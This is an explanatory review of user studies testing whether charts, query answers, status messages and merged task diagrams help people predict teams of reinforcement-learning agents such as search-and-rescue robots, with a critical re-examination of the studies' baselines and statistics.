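# User studies on whether explanations help people predict and work with teams of AI agents

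## What it means to predict a team of agents, and how experiments test it

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents, such as warehouse robots or the units in a strategy game, act in a shared environment. People who supervise or work beside such a team need some idea of what it will do next. Researchers have built tools that explain a team's behaviour in charts, sentences or diagrams, and have tested some of these tools in user studies, which are experiments where people look at the explanations and then answer questions about the agents or carry out a task with them.

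A small search-and-rescue mission in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) shows why a team can be hard to predict. One drone and two ground vehicles move on a grid that also holds a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle together, and removing the obstacle takes both ground vehicles. Any single robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring square.

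Suppose an operator has watched three robots long enough to know their habits. Vehicle 1 clears obstacles, vehicle 2 clears obstacles and helps with victims, and the drone rescues victims and fights fires. Vehicle 1 is now beside an obstacle. Its habits suggest it will clear the obstacle next, but it won't while vehicle 2 is on the far side of the grid with the drone and a victim. To predict vehicle 1, the operator also has to know what the other two robots are doing.

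The habits also leave out the order of events. In the most probable run of the trained team, the drone and vehicle 2 rescue the victim, then the two vehicles remove the obstacle, and then the drone fights the fire. The drone's record is "victim, fire", vehicle 2's is "victim, obstacle" and vehicle 1's is "obstacle". No robot worked on both the obstacle and the fire, so no single record shows which came first. On this map the obstacle blocks the fire, so it must have been removed first, but if the fire were in the open, the same three records would fit either order.

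### Policies

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. In most of this research, the policy is learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earn more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way in a shared environment, so each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

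Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of policy that a trained team can run. A centralised policy is one rule for the whole team, which takes the joint state of all *N* agents, (x¹, …, xᴺ), and gives a probability for each joint action (a¹, …, aᴺ). Under decentralised policies, each agent *i* has its own rule πⁱ, which takes only that agent's local state and gives probabilities for that agent's own actions. Teams can be trained with different information from what they use when they run. Many train with full information and then run on local views, while in other teams each agent trains alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

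A centralised policy is hard to explain because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the policy soon becomes too big to read. For the three robots, Boggess and colleagues reduced the policy to six yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot has detected the victim or the obstacle is gone, and still had 63 states with 577 transitions between them. A four-robot mission had 732 states and 5,048 transitions. Decentralised teams are hard to explain because each agent keeps a separate record. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) assume that agents run without a common clock and record only their own contribution and reward. Vehicle 2's record would then show a rescue without showing who helped. One risk Boggess lists is that careless merging of such records can produce behaviour that never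 occurred.

### Four kinds of explanation

The explanations that researchers have tried on people come in roughly four kinds:

- A policy summary is an overview of what the team usually does. For the three robots it is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each step, and the first column puts the drone and vehicle 2 at the victim.
- A query-based explanation is a short answer to a "when", "why not" or "what" question. To the question of what the drone does when it detects the victim, the answer is that it will most likely rescue the victim. For decentralised teams the wording can carry doubt, as in "task B *may* need to be completed".
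- A live status message is a phrase on the screen that names what the agent is doing at that moment. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used messages such as "Chop Birch Wood" in the building game Minecraft.
- A full decision rule puts the policy itself on display. In the same Minecraft experiments this was a decision tree, a branching diagram of tests on the situation that end in an action, with the currently active branch highlighted.

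The tree contains more information than the status message because it also shows what the agent would do if the situation changed. However, it takes longer to read, which takes time away from the task. Paleja and colleagues could show this tree only because they had designed the agent's policy by hand as small trees with four end points each. A large neural network has no such tree inside it, so any tree drawn for it is an approximation. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the agents do.

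### Three yardsticks

All four kinds of explanation are meant to improve a person's mental model, the internal picture of how the agents behave that the person uses to predict what they will do. Experimenters can't observe a mental model directly, so they measure what a good one should produce. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) adopts an earlier division of these measures into comprehension, team performance and satisfaction, and the studies of agent teams use much the same set.

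Studies usually measure comprehension by scoring people on a prediction task, also called forward simulation, in which they say what the agents will do in a given situation. Simulatability is the degree to which people can reproduce a system's output this way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a simple version of the task, with a single AI that sorts items into two classes. Participants saw an explanation without the AI's answer and predicted that answer on 20 test trials. Half the items belonged to each class, so blind guessing would score 50%. The guessing level is harder to determine with agents, because it depends on how many actions are available and how obvious the right one is. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and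 that predicting the next one may reveal little about the larger plan. They suggest also asking people to identify the agent's goal or sub-goal.

Some studies instead ask factual questions about the team, often while the explanation is still on the screen. Others test situation awareness, which has three levels: knowing the current state, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. Researchers usually measure it by interrupting the task, blanking the display and asking people questions about the situation.

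Team performance is what people and agents achieve together, such as a score or the time they need to finish. Researchers measure it to see whether understanding the agents is useful in practice. Paleja and colleagues timed a person and an agent building a house as an ad hoc team, meaning that the partners had never met or trained together. Gyevnar and Towers suggest also counting conflicts, such as when a person and an agent attempt the same sub-task or block each other's path. A team can do well without explanations, which limits team performance as evidence about them.

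Explanation ratings are participants' scores for qualities such as an explanation's clarity, completeness and trustworthiness, usually from 1 to 5. In the search-and-rescue study, people rated how much they agreed with statements such as "The explanations are satisfying." Ratings measure whether people like an explanation and feel that it helps, which matters if they are going to use it. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on ratings alone. NASA-TLX is a related questionnaire about how demanding people found the task.

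### Designs and statistics

In a between-subject design, each participant gets one version of the explanation, and researchers compare groups. In a within-subject design, every participant gets every version, and researchers compare each person's results across versions. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that the within-subject design usually detects a difference more easily because people who score high under one condition tend to score high under the other, so comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between people. But practice and fatigue carry over from one round to the next, so experimenters shuffle the order of the versions.

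A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not in fact differ. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar set out the American Statistical Association's warnings about this convention. A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and a value just under 0.05 is weak evidence on its own.

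The usual measure of effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If one group averages 7 points, another averages 6 and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens calls these values arbitrary. Some within-subject studies divide instead by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. This can give a larger d for the same difference in averages, so values from within-subject and between-subject studies are not directly comparable.

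A control group that does the same task without explanations lets researchers test whether explanations are better than none, as well as whether one kind is better than another. Shymanski and colleagues included one in a between-subject experiment that was not about agent teams. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. One group of 63 received explanations with real content, another received empty explanations that added no new information, and the control group received none. On ten further problems without help, the group given real explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over the control group was less certain for errors (p = 0.073), although they did earn significantly more bonus money (p = 0.036).

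### A game with two AI advisers

Poor understanding of a team also makes it harder to work out which decision caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Each participant commanded five aircraft and divided them between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Two AI advisers made suggestions by chat: DefenseAI on how many aircraft to use for defence, and OffenseAI on how many to use for attack. Both were trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), and each based its advice only on its own region. Games lasted up to seven minutes. Players made one decision each minute and had 30 seconds to enter it. They could see a running score during the game and a final score at the end, with negative scores shown as zero.

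Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, all video game players aged 18 to 39. It excludes three who played a version with six identical games and one who misused the interface. After two practice games, each person played six test games of varying difficulty. Half of the 26 also saw a confidence score beside each suggestion. Parakh and Feigh pooled both groups for the analysis, so the results do not show whether the scores made any difference.

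Players scored highest when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI in effect advised launching them immediately and together. The timing of attacks mattered less, so the most useful correction after a bad game was to depart from DefenseAI's advice. Parakh and Feigh labelled each game by the player's strategy and checked what changed in the next one. Among players whose defence stayed the same, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, but mostly kept their timing after a good one (p = 0.002 for the dependence on outcome). Parakh and Feigh interpret this as biased error attribution, in which people blame the wrong adviser for a failure.

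The pattern in attack timing is fairly clear, but the evidence for a second result is weaker. Players moved toward more cautious strategies after heavy losses (a score of −4 or lower) than after big wins (p = 0.043). With the cut-off at one point instead of four, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.135). The test also treats pairs of consecutive games as independent, although there were at most 130 pairs from 26 players and each player contributed several.

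The players also may not have misplaced the blame. Attack and defence drew on the same five aircraft, so holding attackers back kept planes in reserve for defence. Parakh and Feigh themselves suggest that players blamed their losses on weak defence and acted on that. This was a sensible guess for people who had known the game for about an hour. The benchmark for a "correct" response is also weak. The best strategy is only the one that scored best in these games, and the reference sequence of advice comes from runs without a human player, which diverged from a participant's game as soon as the participant departed from that sequence.

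Players received no reasons for the suggestions, so the experiment documents the difficulty but doesn't test whether explanations would reduce it. The closing questionnaire asked players what else the advisers should have communicated, with options including the reason for each suggestion and whether an adviser was aware of the other region. Parakh and Feigh left the participants' own accounts of the advisers for later work.

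## Search-and-rescue robots: charts, answers to questions and rejected plans

Unlike players in the naval game, who had to interpret their AI advisers without being given reasons, participants in two studies by Boggess and two colleagues received explanations. In the 2022 study, 116 people used charts, animations and short written answers to work out what search-and-rescue robots would do. In the 2023 study, 88 people read why the robots could not carry out one plan and then judged another. In both studies, people answered far more questions correctly with the new explanations than with the alternatives, but some of the alternatives were so poor that the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

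### How a program makes the charts and answers

Both kinds of explanation start from the reduced, 63-state version of the policy. To build it, a program runs the trained team in simulation, records which features hold for each robot at each step, and calculates the probability of each transition from how often one state leads to another. Every transition in the reduced policy happened at least once in simulation, but a whole path through it may never have happened, because it can join steps from different runs. The researchers choose the features, and the explanations leave out anything those features don't cover.

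The program builds the chart from the most probable path between the start and the finished mission. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The program replaces each probability p with −log p, which turns the product into a sum, and then uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the path with the smallest sum. For the three robots, this path has eight states. The program drops every step at which no robot finished a task, and the remaining steps become the columns of the chart. If two robots have the same task in the same column, they did it together.

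A chart made this way describes one run, and even the most probable run may be fairly rare. If each of the seven steps between the eight states had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole path only about 21% of the time. Readers can also mistake what happens in that run for a rule. In the example, the drone and vehicle 2 rescue the victim, but vehicle 1 could have helped instead.

The program uses a different procedure to write answers. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it sorts the recorded states into those where the drone may rescue the victim and those where it doesn't. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, then finds a short combination of features that separates the two groups, and a template turns that combination into a sentence. For a "why not" question, the program compares the state the person asks about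 with the states in which the robots perform the action. For a "what" question, it collects the actions that the robots took in the situation described.

Boggess and colleagues took this procedure from earlier work on single robots and found that it works badly for teams. The shortest formula can depend on a coincidence, such as where vehicle 1 happened to be when the drone rescued the victim, and it can leave out the partner the drone needs. To solve this, they add a filter by telling the program which robots, features and joint actions matter for each task, for example that a rescue takes the drone and one ground vehicle. The table paraphrases their three examples.

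| Question | Unfiltered answer | Filtered answer |
|---|---|---|
| When does the drone rescue the victim? | When it detects the victim and vehicle 1 does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and vehicle 1 does not detect the obstacle | When the drone and vehicle 1 both detect the victim, or the drone and vehicle 2 both do |
| Why don't the two vehicles remove the obstacle in this state? | Vehicle 1 does not detect it | Vehicle 1 does not detect it and vehicle 2 does not detect it |
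| What does the drone do when it detects the victim? | It can rescue the victim, move or wait | It will most likely rescue the victim |

The filter also makes the program much faster. For a mission with four robots, the filtered program answered "when" and "why not" questions in about 30 milliseconds or less, while the unfiltered one had not answered either after an hour.

### The 2022 experiment

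Boggess and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers through university mailing lists, and 107 of the 116 were under 35. Participants took a multiple-choice online survey and earned a bonus for correct answers. Everyone saw every kind of explanation. One round used charts and another used animations of the same most probable run, with two questions per round. Two other rounds compared filtered with unfiltered answers, and each had a "when", a "why not" and a "what" question for each of two maps.

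All participants answered the same questions, but the study randomized which questions came with which kind of explanation. If one set of questions was slightly harder, this should have affected both kinds about equally. The survey supplied both the queries to the robots and the robots' answers, so the study did not test whether people would know what to ask.

One sample question shows a map with three robots and a victim, with a filtered answer below it: robot 3 rescues the victim when robots 3 and 1 both detect it, or when robots 3 and 2 both do. The participant answers yes or no to whether robot 3 rescues the victim on this map. Robots detect only what is on a neighbouring square, so the participant has to check which robots are next to the victim and compare that with the filtered answer. The explanation stays on the screen, so participants don't need to remember it.

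The sample "why not" question has two maps. On the first, robots 1 and 2 do not remove the obstacle, and the explanation is that neither detects it. The participant decides whether the robots remove the obstacle on the second map, which requires inferring that both must be next to it to do so. The sample "what" question is easier. The explanation is that robot 3 is most likely to move when it does not detect the victim, and the participant picks robot 3's most likely action from five options or answers "I don't know".

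People answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly on average with charts and 0.9 with animations. They got 5.2 of 6 right with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones.

The chart result comes from the fairer of the two comparisons, because the chart and the animation show the same run. In the sample question for both, participants choose which of seven combinations of robots is required to remove an obstacle. Someone guessing on two such questions would get about 0.3 right on average, so people did learn something from the animations. Boggess and colleagues suggest that watching an animation takes longer and gives less information than glancing at a chart. They report no viewing times, so the claim that it takes longer is a guess.

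The figures below are calculated from the paper's averages and standard deviations and do not appear in it. For the animation, an average of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4 means that about four in five people got exactly one of the two questions right. For the charts, an average of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6 is possible only if nearly everyone got both questions right or both wrong, so about one person in ten scored zero. For the filtered answers, an average of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.7 means that some people must have scored 0 or 1 out of 6. If the published figures are right, most people did very well with the new explanations, but a few got almost nothing right.

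### What guessing would score

Boggess and colleagues do not say how many questions a person would get right by guessing. The estimate here is not theirs, and it assumes that all twelve questions had the format of the three published samples. A "when" question and a "why not" question each have two options, so a guess is right half the time. A "what" question has six options, so a guess is right one time in six. Each round had two questions of each type, which gives

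2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 ≈ 2.3 correct answers out of 6.

This equals the average score of people who read the unfiltered answers. The standard deviations are also close, at about 1.1 for pure guessing and 1.0 in the published results. On this estimate, the unfiltered answers did not help people, and the filtered answers raised scores from chance level to nearly full marks.

People could get the guessing score without actually guessing. A reader who trusted the unfiltered text would get some questions right and others wrong for systematic reasons. Suppose the drone is next to the victim, no ground vehicle is near it, and vehicle 1 is far from the fire. According to the unfiltered answer in the table, the drone rescues the victim, but it can't, because it has no partner. On another map, the same reader might be right by luck. For the "what" questions, the text lists three possible actions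 and gives no way to tell which is most likely. Scores from misleading and useless text could easily average out to the guessing score.

Participants had to answer "based on the explanation", so someone who read an unfiltered answer carefully and applied it faithfully could still lose the point if the answer was inaccurate or incomplete. The scores therefore depend on the quality of the text as well as on what participants understood.

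### How strong the statistics are

The published p-value is 0.01 or less for both comparisons, but the degrees of freedom reported for the tests are odd. A t-test compares two averages, and its degrees of freedom reflect how many separate observations it uses. Boggess and colleagues say they ran paired t-tests, which use the difference between each person's two scores. With 116 people there are 116 differences, so the degrees of freedom should be 115. The paper gives 462 for the charts and 1,390 for the written answers, and the conference version has the same numbers.

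The following check is also not from the paper. In the chart rounds, 116 people answered 4 questions each, for a total of 464 answers. In the other rounds they answered 12 each, for a total of 1,392. Subtracting two gives 462 and 1,390, the degrees of freedom of a test that compares two groups of independent single answers. But the answers were not independent, because a person who misreads the map or rushes through the survey will get several questions wrong. Twelve answers from one person therefore carry less information than one answer each from twelve people. A test that ignores this can give a p-value that is too small, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

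The printed degrees of freedom may be the only error. In a paired test, the effect size d equals t divided by the square root of the number of people. Dividing the published t-values of 15.8 and 21.1 by √116 gives 1.5 and 2.0, which match the paper's effect sizes. A test on single answers would have given a d of only about 1.1 for the written explanations. Some evidence points the other way: a test on 1,392 single answers with these averages would give a t-value of about 21.5 for the written explanations, close to the published 21.1. For the charts, however, the same method gives about 12, far from the published 15.8. The published numbers are not enough to determine which test the researchers ran.

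The conclusion doesn't depend on it. The standard deviation of the differences between people's two scores can't be larger than the sum of the two scores' standard deviations. For the charts that sum is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the t-value for 116 people is at least 0.9 / (1.0/√116), or about 9.7. For the written answers the sum is 2.7 and the t-value is at least 11.6. With 115 degrees of freedom, both give p-values far below 0.001, even allowing for rounding in the published figures. On these questions, charts did better than animations, and filtered answers did better than unfiltered ones.

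The survey had only four questions about charts and animations and twelve about written answers. A large number of participants makes it more certain that other people would do similarly on the same questions, but it gives little evidence of how people would do on new ones, such as questions about what the robots do when the mission departs from its most probable path.

### Ratings of charts, animations and answers

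After each round, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust. Although people got twice as many questions right with charts as with animations, they rated charts significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.02). Charts scored close to 4 on every quality. Animations had slightly higher averages on understanding, reliability and trust, but the differences were not significant. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed the movement and the visual effects when robots finished a task.

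Even the completeness result could be due to chance. If charts and animations were equally good on all seven qualities and the ratings were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction for seven tests lowers the threshold to about 0.007 (0.05 divided by seven), and the completeness difference may not pass that. The ratings are probably related, which makes the correction too strict, but one positive result in seven is weak evidence that people noticed the advantage of the charts.

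The difference in ratings was clearer for the written answers. People rated filtered answers higher than unfiltered ones on all seven qualities, and all seven differences would pass the stricter threshold. The largest were in satisfaction and actionability, which here means how well the explanation helps a person know how to answer. So people noticed when a text was useless to them, but they either didn't notice or didn't mind that an animation was harder to learn from than a chart.

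### Rejected plans

After seeing a chart, a user may ask why the robots don't do things in a different order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, built a program that takes an alternative plan from the user, checks whether the trained team could carry it out, and explains what is wrong if it couldn't. The user specifies which robots complete which tasks, and in which order. The plan can leave out tasks, which the robots may then do at any time.

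The program writes the plan as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

P>0 [◊(τ₁ ∧ ◊(τ₂ ∧ ◊ …))]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the first and second tasks in the plan, together with the robots that do them, and ◊ means "eventually". The formula means that there is a non-zero chance that the first task happens, then the second at some later point, and so on. The program searches the reduced policy for a path that fits. If it finds none, it runs the team again from the states that match the plan best and have the fewest samples, then searches again. In the computational tests, it made ten extra runs of up to 50 steps each.

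If the plan still fails, the program finds the task at which it breaks down. It collects the recorded states in which the robots completed that task, finds what those states have in common, and writes this as a reason. Then it changes the plan just enough to remove the problem and checks it again. It repeats these steps until the plan works, so the user gets a reason for every failure. The whole procedure took about two seconds for the search-and-rescue mission with three robots and three tasks, and about a minute and a half with five robots and five tasks.

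The sentences sound more certain than the method allows. "The robots cannot remove the obstacle" means only that no sampled run fits the plan, and ten extra runs could miss a rare behaviour. A reason such as "the fire must come first" may describe a habit of the trained team rather than a physical limit, because the program derives it from what the robots did. The order could be reversed on another map or with another trained team. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge the sampling limit and say that a plan is infeasible "with high probability" if the program draws enough samples.

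### The 2023 experiment

The 88 participants, again recruited through university mailing lists, were about 24 years old on average. Each question presented three plans as small charts. In the published example, Plan A, which the robots can carry out, has robots 2 and 3 fight the fire, then robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle, then robots 1 and 3 rescue the victim. Plan B, an alternative they can't carry out, starts with removing the obstacle, then has robot 1 rescue the victim alone, and ends with fighting the fire.

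The explanation that follows has two parts with the new method. The robots can't start with the obstacle because they must fight the fire first, and they can't complete the rescue as planned because robot 1 needs robot 3's help. The participant then sees Plan C and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the robots can carry it out. Plan C puts the fire first but again leaves robot 1 to rescue the victim alone, so the correct answer is "no".

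For the alternative explanation, Boggess and colleagues adapted a single-agent method to teams and displayed its output in the same layout. This method explains only the first failure in a plan. In the example, the participant would read that the first failed task is removing the obstacle and that the fire must be dealt with first, but would learn nothing about the rescue. The researchers write that people could not answer this question correctly without the missing reason.

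Each participant answered four questions with each method, two about plans with one failure and two about plans with several. On average, people got 3.1 of 4 right with the new explanations and 0.6 with the adapted ones, and this difference is clearly real. This time the 87 degrees of freedom are correct for a paired test with 88 people, and the effect size of 1.8 is consistent with the published t-value of 17.0.

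### Why the score was below guessing

The score of 0.6 out of 4 is the strangest result in the two studies because it is below what guessing would produce. Someone choosing at random among the three options would get about 1.3 right, and someone choosing only between "yes" and "no" would get 2 (these figures are not from the paper). With 88 people, the gap is far too large to be bad luck. People with the adapted explanations either chose wrong answers for a reason or often chose "not sure", which never counted as correct. Boggess and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers, so we can't tell directly how many people did each.

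The instructions make the first possibility likely, because participants had to say whether Plan C was feasible based on the given explanations. A person who has read only that the fire must come first, and sees a plan with the fire first, has good reason to answer "yes". The bonus also makes this possibility more likely, because participants could never earn it by answering "not sure" but might earn it by guessing between the other two options.

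The ratings also suggest that people were misled without knowing it. On average, participants rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities, but the difference was not significant for completeness, defined as having "all the needed information to answer the questions". People who kept answering "not sure" would presumably have felt that something was missing. Boggess and colleagues similarly suggest that the result was weak because participants didn't know how many failures a plan contained, so they couldn't tell that the explanation covered only one.

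However, the adapted text referred to the *first* failed task, which suggests that there may be others. Plan A was also on the screen, and robot 3 helped with the rescue in that plan, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference from Plan C and been unsure. Some of the wrong answers were probably "not sure" for that reason. An operator who is unsure can ask for more information, whereas one who is confidently wrong may send robots on a mission that fails.

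The low scores can't be due only to the adapted method leaving out later failures, because two of the four questions concerned plans with only one failure. Even if every correct answer in the round was to one of these two questions, people got only about 30% of the two right. This is probably because the adapted method did not always identify which robots had to cooperate, the other defect that Boggess and colleagues describe. That omission can mislead a reader even when the plan has only one failure.

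People answered five times as many questions correctly with the new explanations but rated them only slightly higher, and the rating differences are smaller than the paper suggests. Boggess and colleagues report significant differences in understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability. For understanding and detail, the test statistic is Z = −1.6, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, but the paper gives p-values of at most 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. When the p-values are recalculated from the published Z-values, only the differences in satisfaction (about 0.03) and actionability (just under 0.05) remain significant.

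### The problem of the weak baseline

People did better with the filtered answers than with texts that left out a robot's partner, and better with the full list of failures than with texts that explained only the first failure and sometimes missed which robots had to cooperate. In both cases, many of the questions tested the fact that the baseline text omitted, so the improvement is unsurprising. The experiments confirm that people can find the fact in the text and apply it to a new map or plan, which is worth knowing because an accurate sentence can still confuse its readers. They don't show how much the explanations add to what people could work out on their own.

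Neither study had a group without explanations. In the 2022 study, the score of a group given only the maps and questions could have changed the interpretation considerably. A score of about 2.3 would mean that the unfiltered answers neither helped nor hurt and the filtered ones added nearly three correct answers. A score of 4, which is possible because people can often guess sensibly from a map, would mean that the unfiltered answers lowered scores and the filtered ones added only about one correct answer. In the 2023 study, a group without explanations might well have beaten the baseline, since random guessing would have. Compared with guessing between "yes" and "no", the new explanations added about 1.1 correct answers out of 4, less than half of the 2.5 in the published comparison.

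Another useful control group would have received only the rules of the mission. The researchers gave the 2022 program the rule that a rescue takes the drone and a ground vehicle, and the filter used this rule to select what went into the answers. A participant who knew the rule and could see the map might have answered the "when" question about the victim without any explanation of the learned policy. If so, part of the benefit came from teaching people how the mission works, which any clear set of instructions could do. The 2023 method is less open to this objection because it identifies which robots cooperate from the team's recorded behaviour.

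Adapting single-agent methods was a natural choice for the baselines because no established methods for explaining teams were available. The comparison also supports the researchers' technical point that single-agent methods break down when robots depend on one another. But it tests one explanation method against another, and readers may take it as a test of whether explanations help people. In an overview of this research, Boggess writes that the 2022 methods improve user performance, without adding that the improvement is over animations and unfiltered answers. For the written answers, that omission makes the result sound broader than it is.

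The comparison between charts and animations is the least affected of the three, because both formats display the same run and people learned something from each. It supports the modest conclusion that a chart is better than an animation for an operator who has to look up which robots work together. Boggess and colleagues' later study of robots with partial views tested about 20 people per experiment. It again used adapted baselines and had no group without explanations, though its degrees of freedom match the number of people.

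## Robots that act on partial views: explaining what may happen

In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, one policy controlled all the robots, so a program could record what the whole team did at every step. In a decentralised team, each robot acts on its own partial view, and there is only a separate record for each robot. Boggess and colleagues designed explanations for such teams and tested them in two small experiments. The work was published in 2025 and again in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

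These teams are harder to predict because the order of some tasks isn't fixed. The drone might reach the fire before the two vehicles meet at the obstacle in one run, and after they meet in the next. The new explanations therefore separate what must happen from what may happen.

### Merging the robots' records

The program combines the records of one run into a Hasse diagram, a drawing in which arrows connect tasks whose order is known. Tasks with no path of arrows between them could have happened in either order. The three records from the rescue mission described earlier are enough to build such a diagram. Suppose the fire is now in the open, where any robot can reach it.

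1. The program draws a starting point and goes through the drone's record. It adds "victim" with an arrow from the start, then "fire" with an arrow from "victim".
2. Vehicle 2's record also begins with "victim", so the program adds vehicle 2's name to that task. It then adds "obstacle" with an arrow from "victim".
3. Vehicle 1's record contains only "obstacle". The program adds vehicle 1's name there and draws an arrow from the start to "obstacle".
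4. The program deletes arrows that add nothing. The arrow from the start to "obstacle" goes, because the path through "victim" already puts the obstacle after the start.

The result is:

```
start → victim (drone, vehicle 2) → fire (drone)
                                  → obstacle (vehicles 1 and 2)
```

Unlike any single record, the merged diagram shows which robots worked together. It has no path between the fire and the obstacle, so it doesn't specify which was handled first. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram for a run never contradicts a robot's own record and includes every task in it. The proof covers only that run, and the next run may produce a different diagram.

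### How the program chooses between "must" and "may"

To explain when the two vehicles remove the obstacle, the program checks how every other task relates to the obstacle. An arrow leads from the victim to the obstacle, so the answer lists the rescue as a task that *must* happen first. No path connects the fire and the obstacle in either direction, so the answer lists the fire as a task that *may* need to happen first. The program does this for diagrams from many simulated runs and simplifies the result with the same algorithm as in 2022. While simplifying, it treats the doubtful conditions as true so that it doesn't drop a real dependency.

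A "may" can come from a gap in the records or from real variation in what the team does. On the original map, the obstacle blocks the way to the fire, so the fire can't come first, but the three records are the same. Unless the researchers filter out the fire by hand, the answer will still be that the fire may need to come before the obstacle. A "must", like the reasons for rejected plans in 2023, is based on what the robots did in the sampled runs, which may be only a habit.

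The answers to "what" questions are the least reliable. The published algorithm treats a task as certain to come next if it directly followed the task in question in any sampled run, even once. In a food-gathering game with nine agents and nine tasks, when asked what happens after one task, the program listed all eight others as certain to come next.

### The summary experiment

Boggess and colleagues recruited 20 people, about 23 years old on average, through university mailing lists. Instead of showing participants the diagrams, the survey translated them into a table of which robots do which task and a list of ordering rules in plain words. It also showed the three plans that occurred most often in 100 runs, with the frequency of each, and put a red border around the most common one.

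The alternative was a set of side-by-side flowcharts, one per robot, with each robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. Every participant answered six questions with each kind of summary. They had to say whether certain robots can do a task, which robots are most likely to do it, and whether one task must always come before another.

People answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01, d = 0.96). If four of the six questions had only two possible answers, people who guessed would probably average at least 2 (this estimate is not from the paper). The new summaries helped, but people using them still missed nearly two of the six questions on average with the table and the rules in front of them.

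The flowcharts could also mislead. Suppose the drone always rescues the victim with one of three ground vehicles, each in a third of the runs. The drone's most likely sequence then includes the rescue, but none of the vehicles' do. Someone who reads the highlighted sequences together will conclude that the drone rescues the victim alone, which never happens.

Boggess and colleagues report only total scores, so we can't tell which part of the new summary made the difference. It could have been the ordering rules, which are the new idea, or the table that shows who works together. It could also have been the frequencies, which apply to whole-team plans in the summary but to single robots in the flowcharts.

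People answered about as quickly with both kinds of summary and sometimes faster with the new one, such as on questions about the most likely robots, though the paper gives no times. After learning how accurate their answers were, participants also rated both kinds from 1 to 5 on the same seven qualities as in 2022. This feedback should have led them to favor the summaries that gave them better scores, but they rated the new ones higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04). One such result in seven is weak evidence, as it was for the charts in 2022. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people were used to flowcharts.

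### The explanation experiment

The second experiment tested written answers about a rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. It had 21 participants, whose average age was about 24. Each person answered two "when", two "why not" and two "what" questions with each method. As in 2022, the explanation stayed on the screen. In the sample "what" question, the text lists the victim and the obstacle as tasks that will come after robot 2 checks the stairs, and the fire as one that may. The participant then ticks every task that could come next.

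People did better with the new explanations on all three types of question (p ≤ 0.01 for each). The effect sizes were 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". These are very large, but they are within-subject effect sizes, which mainly show that the gain was consistent. They imply that at least 18 of the 21 people answered more "when" questions correctly with the new explanations, and that at least 19 did so for each of the other two types.

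With two questions per type, a person's score could only be 0, 1 or 2, and two questions cover little of what an operator might want to know. As in the earlier studies, the size of the gain depends heavily on whether the questions tested facts that only one of the texts contained.

The ratings favoured the new explanations on all seven qualities, with p-values from about 0.001 to 0.011 when recalculated from the published statistics. Nobody rated the older method higher on completeness or trust. But the trust statistics suggest that only eight or nine of the 21 people scored the two methods differently, so most trusted both equally. The paper mentions telling participants their accuracy before the survey only for the summary experiment. If participants were again told their accuracy first here, part of the preference may be a reaction to having scored well.

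### What the comparison isolates

Boggess and colleagues produced the older method's explanations by applying a single-agent procedure to each robot separately and combining the results into one list. That list could leave out a dependency between robots and include conditions that mattered to only one of them, and it contained no "may" statements. Like the earlier studies, the experiment had no group without explanations, so it measures only the value of stating coordination and uncertainty in an explanation.

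The study also doesn't separate the effect of explaining coordination from the effect of explaining uncertainty. That would have required a third version of the explanations, one that described the robots' cooperation but left out the "may" statements. In the sample "what" question, a reader needs the "may" line to know that the fire could come next. The published "why not" question offers "yes", "maybe" and "no" as answers, and someone whose text never mentions a possible requirement has little reason to choose "maybe". In that example, however, the list of possible requirements is empty, so not every question depended on uncertainty.

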